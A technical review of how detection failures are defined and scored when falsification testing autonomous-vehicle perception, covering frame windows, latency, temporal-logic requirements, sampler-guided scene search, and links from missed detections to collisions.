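Whether a run fails can depend on how the window moves. Suppose a run fails when the detector misses the vehicle in at least two frames of a five-frame window, and it misses the vehicle only in frames 5 and 6. If the tester cuts the run into separate blocks of five frames, the misses fall into different blocks and the run passes. If the window slides forward one frame at a time, the run fails.

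A limit in frames means little without the frame rate. The nuScenes tracking benchmark scores only two frames a second and skips the roughly five camera images between one scored frame and the next. One missed frame there represents half a second, the same as five missed frames at 10 frames a second.

nuScenes counts missed frames, and Hoss notes that it also measures how long a system takes to start tracking an object and how long the longest gap in the track lasts. It averages both times over many objects, which suits ranking trackers but can hide the one case that a falsification search is meant to find. If a system tracks 19 cars without a gap and loses the twentieth for three seconds, the average longest gap is 0.15 seconds. A search would need the maximum instead. The tester must also decide what delay to record for a car that the system never finds, since there is no first detection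 to time.

No single number of frames suits every distance either. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle needs about 26 metres to stop, as calculated earlier. If a stopped car comes into view at 40 metres, the detector can miss it in the first nine frames and the vehicle can still stop. If it comes into view at 30 metres, the detector can miss only the first two. A rule that allows five misses in a row would pass a run that ends in a collision at 30 metres, while a rule that allows only one would count harmless misses at 40 metres as failures.

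When the system under test includes a tracker, the tester also has to decide whether to match single frames, whole tracks or parts of tracks. Suppose a car is in view for 20 frames, the detector misses it in frame 10, and the tracker then treats it as a new car, so that it ends up with two tracks. Matching frame by frame gives one miss. Matching whole tracks one to one gives 10 misses and 9 false positives if the longer track is matched to the car, because the shorter one can't be matched to it as well. Hoss describes matching parts of tracks and recording the change of identity as a separate error. He also accepts that a tester may leave out a single missed frame if somebody can prove that it doesn't matter to the driving task.

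### A box that arrives late

Detectors need time to compute, and the tester has to decide whether that time counts. The simplest method compares each box with the cars' true positions when the camera took the picture. Hoss points out that this ignores how the delay affects a vehicle on the road. A detector that needs a second per picture scores the same as one that needs a hundredth of a second.

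Alternatively, the tester can compare the box with the true positions at the moment the box reaches the planning module. Suppose the detector takes 0.15 seconds and the vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 metres per second. The vehicle moves 2.25 metres in that time, so a box that was exactly right when the image was taken now puts the car 2.25 metres too far away. Its top-view IoU with a car 4.5 metres long is 0.33, and it also fails the 2-metre limit on the distance between centres, so it counts as a miss and a false positive instead of a match. Software can correct for this using the vehicle's own speed. Correcting for an oncoming car at the same speed is harder, because that car has also moved 2.25 metres.

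This detector also can't keep up with 10 frames a second. Running on one frame at a time, it processes at most two out of three, so recall can't exceed 0.67 if skipped frames count as misses. Every run would then fail a rule that allows no missed frames. Hoss suggests that if the computing time is known, a test can separate misses caused by slowness from misses caused by failing to recognise a vehicle. The nuScenes benchmark lets teams report their own speed but doesn't score it.

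The same question comes up when a car leaves. A tracker that keeps a box for nine frames after losing a car will do the same after a car has left, and each leftover box is a false positive unless the rule makes an exception.

### Writing a requirement as a formula

Requirements about time are easy to misread in English, so some researchers write them in temporal logic, as formulas that a program can check, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". Signal temporal logic, which testers use for requirements on the whole vehicle, works on signals such as speed. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) explains that this logic suits detectors badly because the number of objects changes from frame to frame and it can't compare objects in different frames.

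Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) in 2018 to fill this gap. A TQTL formula can refer to every object in a frame, or to some object in it, and can use the object's identifier, class and confidence. It can also store a frame's time and measure the time elapsed since then. But TQTL can't describe where boxes are relative to each other. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which adds operations on regions, such as the overlap of two boxes. PerceMon, a program that checks formulas while the vehicle is driving, uses a similar extension.

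One STPL requirement is that each object in a frame must exist in the next two frames within one second. The formula is

□ ∀Id₁@x. ( new(Id₁) ⇒ □ ( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂ ) ),

where new(Id₁) abbreviates a longer expression. In words:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ ∀Id₁@x | In every frame, take each object, call it Id₁, and store the frame and its time as x |
| new(Id₁) | Go on only if no object in the previous frame had this identifier |
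| □ ( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ | Check that frame and every later one that is at most one second and at most two frames after it |
| ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂ | Each of these frames must contain an object with the same identifier |

The formula applies only when an object is new, a condition the English sentence omits. Suppose the detector finds a car in frames 1 to 3 and loses it in frame 4. This violates the English requirement, because the car in frame 3 is missing from the next frame. The formula still holds, because the car is new only in frame 1 and is still detected in frames 2 and 3.

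Another requirement limits how fast a detector may lose confidence. An object's confidence must not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below 10 a second during the first of them. The formula works in three steps:

1. Store the time and confidence of each object in each frame.
2. Search the next two seconds for a frame in which the same object has less than 0.9 times the stored confidence.
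3. If there is one, require that the frame rate, counted from the stored frame, was below 10 at some point in the first second.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider this too strict. If the detector's confidence in a car goes from 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.64, the formula fails from the second frame, although the detector ends up about as confident as it began. Their revised formula compares later values only with the object's first one, so it allows much larger drops. For example, a distant car satisfies it if the detector's confidence starts at 0.40, climbs to 0.95 and falls back to 0.37.

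The exception for slow frames is also generous. If a single frame arrives after 0.12 seconds instead of 0.1, the frame rate at that moment is 8.3 per second, which is enough to excuse any loss of confidence over the two seconds.

### What the formulas found in recorded data

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested their formulas on SqueezeDet's boxes for six consecutive KITTI frames, which they treated as 0.04 seconds apart. They assigned the object identifiers by hand. The detections failed both requirements. The detector's confidence in a cyclist fell from 0.75 to 0.57 between the first two frames, a 24% drop.

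The other failure comes partly from the identifiers. A pedestrian on the right of the picture is object 4 in the first frame, and what appears to be the same pedestrian is object 3 in the second. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.68, so the detector probably found the person both times, but the formula requires object 4, which is missing from the second frame. In the last two frames, there is no box near that position, which looks like a real miss. The formula doesn't distinguish a real miss from a mix-up of identifiers. As a substitute for identifiers, the researchers propose accepting an object of the same class whose box overlaps the earlier one, but this makes the formulas more complex.

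They also required that an object keep its class once it has one. They justified this with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian but the software didn't settle on one class for her and so couldn't predict her path. In the six pictures, object 2 is classified as a cyclist in four frames and as a pedestrian in the third and fifth. It would fail even under the relaxed limit of 4 in 5, because any five consecutive frames include both pedestrian frames.

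Some passes are weak evidence that a detector works. Under one requirement, when a pedestrian is detected with a confidence above 0.8, that confidence must not fall below 0.7 during the next second. A detector that never scores a pedestrian above 0.8 always passes. The six pictures pass for this reason, since their highest pedestrian score is exactly 0.80.

The same method can check labels. One formula requires any object that disappears away from the edges of the frame to have another object in front of it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used it to check the "largely occluded" labels in KITTI's 21 tracking sequences and found inconsistencies in 17. In one sequence of 390 frames, the formula picked out three in less than two seconds. These labels help decide which cars KITTI requires a detector to find, so a miss can be excused because of a wrong label.

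In one nuScenes frame, a car is visible in the camera image but has no label because no laser points fell on it. The label appears in the next frame. If a detector finds the car in both frames, the first detection has no label to match and can count as a false positive.

### Checking without ground truth

Most of these formulas need no ground truth, so a tester can run them on unlabeled recordings from any drive. But they only compare the detector's output with itself, so they miss consistent errors, such as a car that the detector never finds or a billboard that it boxes as a car in every frame. A car that leaves the picture also violates a naive rule that objects must persist, even if the detector is correct.

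Balakrishnan and colleagues deal with departing cars by ignoring objects near the edges of the picture. Their rule requires any other object detected with a confidence above 0.8 to have been detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. A car that drives out from behind a parked van in the middle of the picture still breaks this rule, although the detector has made no error.

Because the rule works backwards from objects in the current frame, it also never reports a car that the detector loses for good. If the car comes back with confidences of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85, the rule doesn't report the gap either.

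A companion rule requires an object's box to overlap at least 30% with its box in the previous frame, which should catch boxes that jump. As published, the formula is satisfied if any object in the previous frame is either a different object or the same object with enough overlap, so it can't fail when that frame contains two or more objects. Balakrishnan and colleagues monitored both rules in CARLA, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They report that each check took less than a thousandth of a second per frame with 10 objects, but not how often the detector broke the rules.

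In an older method, Ramanagopal and colleagues used a tracker to predict where each car should be in the next frame and compared the predictions with the detector's boxes. They flagged a possible miss wherever a tracked car had no matching detection with an IoU of at least 0.5. Many of these flags were false alarms, such as duplicate tracks, so they trained a classifier on simulated images to separate real misses from false alarms using features such as position, size and the number of overlapping boxes.

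On KITTI, treating every such disagreement as a miss gave an average precision of 0.65 for the detector SSD, and the classifier raised it to 0.87. For RRC, a stronger detector, it rose from 0.87 to 0.94. Both detectors are now old. More importantly, the scores cover only the disagreements, so they leave out any car that the detector never found and the tracker therefore never followed. The team also compared the left and right images from a stereo camera, which can reveal a miss before any track exists if the detector finds the car in one image.

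### Losing confidence on the way to a stop sign

A newer test checks consistency against an object whose position the testers know. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on the same pictures of stop signs, set every score below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five. The average must reach 0.75 before the vehicle is within its stopping distance, which they calculated as 25.55 metres at 30 mph on a dry road, and must then not drop below 0.75 as the vehicle gets closer. The same rule would work for a stopped car.

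They tested 972 scenes in CARLA, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenes had more extreme weather and further obstacles such as trees, poles and graffiti. They then drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a standing person. Of the weather conditions, fog and low sun did the most harm. The table shows some of the runs they describe.

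| Run | Average score at the stopping distance | Average score during the approach |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, clear weather, ambulance partly in front of the sign | About 0 | Reaches 0.75 only within 13.55 m |
| CARLA, night and rain, same ambulance | Close to 0 | 0.68 at 16.55 m, 0.55 at 13.55 m, 0.75 at about 12.55 m |
| CARLA, heavy rain and fog, tree partly in front of the sign | 0.70 | Above 0.75 at 19.55 m, then below again; steady from about 8 m |
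| Real car, 10 mph | Above 0.75 (at 6 m) | Above 0.75 from 28 m, falls from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, recovers at 7 m |
| Real car, 25 mph | 0 (at 19 m) | Reaches 0.75 just before 13 m |

In the real run at 10 mph, the detectors detected the sign clearly for 16 metres, lost it somewhere between 12 and 7 metres, and recovered by the stopping distance. A tester who checked only the score at that distance would pass the run, which is why the rule needs its second half. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a drop could make the driving software abort braking, but they didn't test this, and a human was driving.

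Averaging makes the rule strict. If one of the five detectors finds nothing, the other four must average 0.94 to reach 0.75. If two find nothing, the average can't exceed 0.60, even if the other three score 1.00. A small reversal may therefore come from one or two detectors, so it doesn't show that the detector in a particular vehicle would lose the sign. The fall to 0.15 is different because, at that average, at most three of the five can still have reported the sign, all with low scores.

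The researchers say a significant portion of the simulated runs met the rule, but they don't count the failures. The selected cases show that confidence can reverse, but not how often it does. CARLA's images also lack motion blur and simplify the weather.

They also used the spread of the five scores to flag trouble, and the spread was wide in most of the failed runs. But at 25 mph it was very narrow at the stopping distance, because all five detectors missed the sign. A monitor that checked only for disagreement would have raised no alarm.

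## How does the definition change which scenes are found?

A failure rule determines whether the detector failed on a given scene. In many falsification studies, it also influences which scene the tester tries next, so two rules can lead to different counterexamples even with the same scenario program, simulator and detector.

### How a search chooses scenes

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced the VerifAI toolkit, which runs searches of this kind. The tester describes the possible scenes, for instance with a Scenic program. A sampler picks a scene, the simulator runs it, and a monitor function that the tester supplies returns a score. Passive samplers ignore the scores, while active samplers use the scores of earlier scenes to pick the next one.

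The simplest passive sampler draws scenes at random. Another uses the Halton sequence, which spreads scenes more evenly. The i-th value of a feature is i written in a prime base, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. A second feature uses base 3 and starts with 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. If the features are a car's position across the road and its distance, the first scene has the car halfway across and a third of the way along the allowed range of distances.

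With a passive sampler, the failure rule is used only to count failures, but the count still depends on the sampler. In the 2018 study behind the 0.75 rule, Dreossi and colleagues found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 random attempts and 287 with the Halton sequence. Both methods should cover the whole space, so they should find similar shares of counterexamples, and the gap is too wide to be chance. The paper doesn't explain it. One possible cause is that Halton points can fall into regular patterns when a scene has many features, and these scenes had 14.

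*D4+* (2025) describes active search as a loop of choosing a scene, simulating it, computing its score and letting an optimisation algorithm choose the next scene. By convention, a negative score marks a counterexample, so the algorithm looks for low scores. Cross-entropy sampling keeps a probability distribution over scenes and shifts it towards the kinds of scene that scored low. Bayesian optimisation, described in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), fits a model to a few simulated scenes to predict the scores of all the others. It then simulates the most promising scene, refits the model and repeats.

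In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) rate a scene by its predicted score minus a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty. If scene A has a predicted score of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and scene B has 0.75 with an uncertainty of 0.20, a multiple of 2 gives ratings of 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B. The search simulates B because its prediction is so uncertain that its true score could be much lower.

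According to the 2019 paper, passive samplers suit a tester who wants diverse counterexamples, and active samplers efficiently generate counterexamples that resemble each other. In the 2018 study, the original detector averaged 61.7% precision and 74.3% recall on counterexamples from passive random sampling, and 37.2% and 48.7% on those from active cross-entropy sampling, so the active search had found scenes that were much harder for the detector. But retraining on these scenes raised recall by only 6 points on average over the test sets, compared with almost 15 for the random ones.

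### What the score reveals before a failure

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) notes that the success of search-based testing depends strongly on the score that guides the search. The simplest score is a yes or no. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* recreates the 2018 detector search with a monitor that returns only true or false, while the monitors in most other falsification examples on the page return a number.

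In the 2018 study, about one random scene in 97 broke the 0.75 rule. With a yes/no score, every scene scores the same until the first failure, so until then an active sampler has no more information than a passive one. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024), a study of robot arms, calls a score based on success or failure "sparse". The tutorial's search makes 20 attempts by default, and at one failure in 97 it would find no failures about four times in five.

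Once the search has found some failures, a yes/no definition of failure can guide it. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) added a sampler that divides each feature's range into buckets. The sampler favours buckets that have produced a large share of counterexamples and buckets it has rarely tried.

An image in the 2019 paper shows a counterexample in which SqueezeDet reported only one of two cars. The paper doesn't give the boxes or scores, so the table below uses an invented series of scenes that leads to the same result. In every scene, the detector finds the first car with an IoU of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.95, while its box on the second car gets worse and finally disappears. The detector discards boxes with a confidence below 0.4. The last column gives the margin for the second car, which is the smaller of IoU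 − 0.5 and confidence − 0.4.

| Box on the second car | 0.75 rule | F1 | Lowest IoU | Lowest confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU 0.85, confidence 0.90 | Passes | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| IoU 0.70, confidence 0.75 | Passes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| IoU 0.55, confidence 0.55 | Passes | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| IoU 0.45, confidence 0.45 | Fails | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
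| No box | Fails | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The yes/no verdict and F1 stay the same across the first three rows, so neither shows that the detector is close to failing. F1 then rises when the box disappears, so a search for the lowest F1 would select a scene with a badly placed box over one where the car has no box.

IoU and confidence fall steadily, which gives an active sampler a direction to follow. But both stay at 0 once the box is gone, so they can't separate a car that the detector almost found from one that it didn't respond to at all. Keeping the boxes below the confidence threshold would let the scores fall a little further before they reach 0. A tester must also decide how to score a missing box. Averaging IoU over only the boxes that the detector drew would give the last row 0.90, the best value in the table. Another weakness of confidence is that it can be low for a perfectly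 placed box.

The threshold for counting a score as a violation also affects which scenes are found. In the example on VerifAI's *Basic Usage* page, a scene counts as a violation if the monitor returns less than 0.5. This works when the monitor returns true or false, but if a tester switched it to F1 and kept the same threshold, the picture with one missed car out of two would pass.

### Combining several conditions

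A single margin can cover several conditions. When all of them must hold, the standard method in temporal logic is to use the smallest of their margins as the score, as Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) do in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*.

If a scene's score is the smallest margin by which the detector meets the criteria, the search depends on the units used. Suppose a box must have an IoU above 0.5 and lie within 2 metres of the car's true position. A box with an IoU of 0.7 and a position error of 0.8 metres has margins of 0.2 and 1.2, so the score is the IoU margin, 0.2. If the tester records distances in kilometres, the position margin becomes 0.0012, and that becomes the score. Every scene still passes or fails as before, but an active sampler will try different scenes. Testers can divide each margin by a typical value, but the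 choice of that value also affects the search.

Combining conditions can hide a search's progress toward a failure. Viswanadha and colleagues ran simulations in which a test car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other vehicles. When they counted a run as unsafe only if it broke all five conditions, cross-entropy sampling found no counterexamples. The standard scoring for such a combination uses the largest of the five margins, so a run's score depends only on the vehicle the test car stayed farthest from, even if it came close to the other four.

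They then kept the five scores separate and ranked them by importance. Their bucket sampler found runs that broke four conditions with one simulator, and all five with several simulators in parallel. They changed the sampler as well as the scoring, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

The 2019 paper describes writing a formal specification for perception as extremely difficult, if not impossible, and VerifAI instead scores the behaviour of the whole vehicle. In one experiment, a simulated car had to change lanes around traffic cones and a broken-down car, and was scored on how well it kept its distance from the cones and avoided overshooting. The low scores revealed that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, although nobody had written a rule about bounding boxes for cones.

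### Maps of a detector's weak spots

In their 2017 study of detectors, Dreossi and colleagues also mapped two possible scores, IoU and confidence. They placed one car model, a Honda Civic, at 1,000 positions from the Halton sequence on one country road, and plotted both scores for each picture against the car's position.

For the detector YOLO, both scores fell as the car got farther away, and there was a blind area on the far left. An active sampler that followed either score would probably concentrate on distant cars. SqueezeDet had high scores almost everywhere, with one blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. Scenes around that spot score well, so a search could miss it unless an early sample landed there. The researchers caution that the maps apply only to that background and car.

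Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia mapped brightness along with position. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, which label a whole picture and draw no boxes, so each of the 1,000 points is either right or wrong. AlexNet tended to recognise the car in either of the two lanes but not between them. Inception-v3 made an isolated mistake within a cluster of correct answers.

They also interpolated between the points. On 300 random pictures, the interpolated map disagreed with AlexNet 8.7% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.3% of the time. Bayesian optimisation relies on similar predictions, so it can also miss an isolated failure.

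### How a search exploits a loose rule

An active sampler moves towards scenes with lower scores, including scenes the tester never meant to count as failures. If the rule uses full-extent boxes and has no visibility limit, even a perfect box around the visible part of a car gets a lower IoU as a wall hides more of the car from one side. The IoU falls to 0 when nothing shows. A search for low IoU would therefore settle on cars that are almost entirely hidden. This is a prediction based on how the samplers work, not a reported result.

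Random sampling has a milder form of the problem. Suppose 5% of scenes contain a car that is more than 90% hidden, which the detector always misses, and in another 1% the detector makes a genuine error on a visible car. Testing 10,000 scenes would then produce about 500 counterexamples with hidden cars and 100 with visible ones.

The image generator in the 2018 study checks that cars are visible, and Kim and colleagues limit position and distance in their one-car program. Such limits reduce the problem but also move it to the edge of what they allow. If the rule excludes cars that are more than 50% hidden or more than 50 metres away, a search for low scores will tend to collect cars that are 49% hidden or 49 metres away. A tester can check for this by moving the limit and searching again. If the counterexamples move with it, they reflect the limit more than the detector.

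The pass mark can have a similar effect. Under the 0.75 rule, a picture with three cars can pass with one extra box, but a picture with one or two cars cannot. If extra boxes are equally common in pictures with one, two and three cars, an active sampler will come to favour pictures with fewer cars.

### Seven scenes under four rules

The next table applies four rules to seven invented scenes. Each scene lasts 20 frames at 10 frames a second, and the distances between vehicles stay constant. The detector makes the same error in every frame, except in the scene with a single missed frame. All boxes not mentioned fit perfectly.

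- The 0.75 rule and the F1 rule (F1 above 0.8) work as before, with one-to-one matching at an IoU above 0.5.
- The cutoff rule fails a picture if any car that is within 50 metres and no more than 50% hidden lacks a box with an IoU of at least 0.7. It ignores extra boxes.
- The three-frame rule fails a scene if the detector misses a car with nothing in front of it, within 26 metres, for three frames running. That is the stopping distance at 54 km/h, calculated earlier. It accepts any box with an IoU above 0.5 and ignores extra boxes.

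The first two rules come from studies of still pictures, which include no method for judging a scene of several frames. In the table, a scene fails under either of these rules or the cutoff rule if any frame fails. A single picture can't fail under the three-frame rule because that rule needs a sequence.

| Scene | 0.75 rule | F1 rule | Cutoff rule | Three-frame rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car at 8 m, with three well-fitting boxes | Fails (precision 0.33) | Fails (0.50) | Passes | Passes |
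| Four cars, the nearest missed at 15 m | Passes (recall 0.75) | Passes (0.86) | Fails | Fails |
| Two cars, the second 60% hidden and missed | Fails (recall 0.50) | Fails (0.67) | Passes | Passes |
| One car, missed at 70 m | Fails (recall 0) | Fails (0) | Passes | Passes |
| One car at 20 m, with a concentric box at three-quarter scale (IoU 0.56) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| One car at 20 m, missed in one frame of 20 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
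| One car found, plus a box in an empty lane | Fails (precision 0.50) | Fails (0.67) | Passes | Passes |
| Scenes that fail | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Every scene fails at least one of the four rules and passes at least one. The only scene that fails the three-frame rule, in which the detector misses the nearest car at 15 metres, passes both rules from the SqueezeDet studies.

The three-frame rule also misses some failures. It passes the car with the small box, although software that estimates distance from apparent size would put that car at 27 metres instead of 20. It also passes the box in the empty lane, which could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

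Small changes in the rules would change several results. If the tester pooled the counts over all 20 frames, the scene with one missed frame would have a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.97 and would pass the first two rules. If duplicates counted as matches, the first scene would also pass the 0.75 rule. So three, four or five scenes could fail that rule with the same pass mark. If the cutoff rule counted extra boxes, its total would rise from three to five.

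### Failure rates and explanations

How much a change to the detector appears to help can depend on the rule. If a developer removed the duplicate boxes and the box in the empty lane, the number of failing scenes would drop from five to three under the 0.75 rule and the F1 rule, but it would not drop under the cutoff rule or the three-frame rule.

The length of a scene also matters. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of frames, and each failure is independent of the others. If a single failed frame makes the whole scene a failure, 18% of 20-frame scenes and 87% of 200-frame scenes fail.

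Estimating a failure rate also requires a sampler that isn't steered toward failures. Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of an unsafe run only from Halton samples, which they treat as an approximation of random sampling. Kim and colleagues drew scenes at random with Scenic and used F1 only to label the pictures, so their rates describe how often the detector fails within each program. The share of counterexamples in an active search doesn't measure how often the detector fails, because it rises as the search gets better at finding failures.

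Explanations learned from pass/fail labels also depend on the failure rule. Six of the seven scenes have one or two cars, and five of those six fail the F1 rule, while the scene with four cars passes. A program searching for conditions associated with failure could report that the detector fails when there are fewer than three cars. That pattern comes largely from the pass mark, which allows one missed car out of four but not one out of two. Under the cutoff rule, the same program would find that every failure involves a car 15 to 20 metres away.

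In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the conditions learned for failure covered few of the failures in the test images, and in some cases none. They attribute this to the small number of failing images. A label that mixes missed cars with duplicate detections would make such conditions even harder to learn.

Tables that list only counterexamples can be misread. The 2018 study looked for the direction in which its counterexamples varied most, and the first car's sideways position had the largest weight, at 0.74. The paper concludes that the detector isn't robust to changes in that position. For a later experiment, where that weight was 0.77, it concludes that the detector is more sensitive to image alterations than to the cars' positions. Neither analysis includes the pictures that passed, so neither shows whether position varied more among failures than among scenes in general.

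### What a study must report

Studies that use the same failure rule may still not be comparable if they use different simulators. *SimFusion* (2026), which tests driving software and not detectors alone, took samples of runs that had passed in a simple simulator and repeated them in a more detailed one. Of the repeated runs, 20% failed in one test of automatic emergency braking and 16% failed in a test of the system FrenetiX.

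For others to apply a different rule to its scenes, a study needs to publish more than its counterexamples and a failure rate.

| What to record | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| Scene features, scenario program, random seed, simulator version and rendered frames | Run the scene again, and spot objects that the program didn't ask for |
| Each vehicle's class, distance and motion, its full-extent and visible-part boxes, and how much of it is hidden or outside the image | Apply other limits and other box conventions |
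| Every box from the detector with its confidence, before the threshold and non-maximum suppression | Change the confidence threshold, the suppression limit and the match rule |
| Frame times and the speed of the camera car | Apply rules about consecutive frames and stopping distance |
| Every attempt, including scenes that passed | Calculate failure rates, and find scenes that fail only under another rule |
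| The sampler, its settings and the score that guided it | Judge whether the sample can support a failure rate |

Testers can easily lose the passing scenes. The example configuration in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* saves samples that violate the requirement and discards the rest. If a tester ran the seven scenes with that configuration and the 0.75 rule, the scene in which the detector missed the nearest of four cars would not be saved, so nobody could rescore it later.

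Saving everything doesn't make up for scenes the search never tried. An active search under the 0.75 rule may try few pictures with four cars, so its records can't show how often the detector misses the nearest of four. If the sampler draws scenes from a known distribution, as cross-entropy sampling does, the study can record how likely each draw was, and others can weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Bayesian optimisation, in the form described above, calculates which scene to try next instead of drawing it at random, so there is no probability to record. The simplest remedy is to run a separate random sample alongside the search and publish both.

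## Do detection failures lead to collisions?

Whether a missed car leads to a crash depends on the vehicle's speed, its other sensors and the software that acts on the bounding boxes. One way to find out is compositional falsification, which first identifies the situations where the detector's output can affect the outcome, then looks for errors only there. Dreossi and colleagues developed this method in the same study that mapped the weak spots of AlexNet and Inception-v3.

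### Searching only where an error could matter

Their main example is a simulated vehicle with automatic emergency braking. It approaches a stationary car from up to 60 metres away, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and must not hit it. Radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier, which only indicates whether the picture contains a car.

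Nobody could test this system on every possible picture. A colour picture of 1,000 × 600 pixels has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each. The method therefore starts without any pictures:

1. Simulate the vehicle with a perfect classifier and record the starting speeds and distances from which it avoids a collision.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Take the starting points that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty.
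4. Generate pictures of a car at the distances in that region, vary the car's sideways position and the brightness, and look for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the whole system with the real classifier on those pictures. If the vehicle collides, the run is a counterexample for the whole system. If not, update the region and search again.

Misclassification can cause a collision only in scenarios where the vehicle would stop in time with a perfect classifier but crash with one that is always wrong.

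The table shows six runs, all in the region of uncertainty, in which AlexNet failed to recognise the car. The last column gives the smallest distance to the stopped car. A negative value means a collision. The simulated vehicle apparently drives on through the obstacle after a collision, so the size of a negative value is a poor measure of how bad the crash was.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest distance |
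|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 m |

The researchers call the errors in the last three runs "benign" because the vehicle stopped anyway. They also checked that the errors caused the collisions. They moved the car sideways in the picture to where AlexNet recognised it and kept the speed and distance the same. The second run then ended 9.09 metres from the car and the third 12.41 metres.

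No simple limit separates the harmful errors from the harmless ones. The vehicle that started at 24 mph, 35 metres from the car, was 3.3 seconds away and stopped, while the one that started at 25 mph and 40 metres was 3.6 seconds away and crashed. The researchers don't explain this.

They also tested the isolated mistake they had found in Inception-v3. In that picture, the car is only 4.88 metres away, a distance at which the system uses radar and ignores the camera. From there, the vehicle collides at any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, whether or not the classifier recognises the car. Testing the classifier alone would produce a counterexample, but correcting that mistake would not prevent any of these collisions.

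In a second example, a simulated car with no radar as a backup brakes whenever a neural network reports a cow on the road. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the redness of the picture, then ran the simulation with the images the network misclassified. Most of these runs ended in a collision, though the researchers give no count.

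The method is harder to apply to a detector that draws boxes. When a car is in the picture, a yes/no classifier can only miss it. A detector can also put the car too far away, or find it in one frame and lose it in the next, and either error may be worse than never finding it. A region of uncertainty based on constant misses could therefore be too small. *EMPERROR* (2024) uses a model that generates plausible detector errors, including misses, false positives and inaccurate boxes, instead of assuming the detector is always wrong. It then searches for the errors that make a given planner break a safety constraint.

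### A failure rule without boxes

A tester can also leave boxes out of the failure rule. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) required only that the centre of the vehicle stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of a pedestrian. The vehicle, running the open-source driving system Apollo 3.5, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers used Scenic to vary when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

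About 2% of the 1,294 simulations broke the rule. The researchers repeated two unsafe cases, three marginal ones and two clearly safe ones on a test track, using a real car and a pedestrian dummy. In the unsafe cases, 5 of 8 track runs broke the rule, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. In the other cases, 1 of 15 runs broke it.

They then replayed the recordings to find the likely cause of each violation:

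| Likely cause | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The software alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking | 4 |
| Prediction | The software expected the pedestrian to walk around the car | 1 |
| Perception | The software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second | 1 |

The perception failure caused the only collision. Even a perfect detector would probably have left the other five violations in place.

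Rules about the vehicle also involve choices, such as measuring distance from the car's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre but the side is only 0.95 metres away, so a pedestrian can be closer to the centre and still be in less danger. The smallest distance was 2.06 metres in the run with the collision and 1.58 metres in another run, where the car didn't touch the dummy. An active search guided by this distance would rate the run without a collision as worse.

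### Feeding a vehicle wrong objects

Researchers can measure how often each kind of error leads to a crash by inserting errors into the list of objects that perception passes to the driving software. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in 9,661 simulated runs and compared them with 8,695 runs without inserted errors (*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The vehicle had to cross a one-way street between five cars that had the right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller predicted the gaps between the cars and timed the crossing to fit one.

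Without inserted errors, the vehicle collided in roughly 1% of runs. The table shows how much each kind of error multiplied the odds of a collision.

| Error | Odds of a collision, compared with no inserted error |
|---|---|
| One crossing car missing | 5.20 |
| Everything within one sector of the view missing | 4.92 |
| Car positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| An extra car that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
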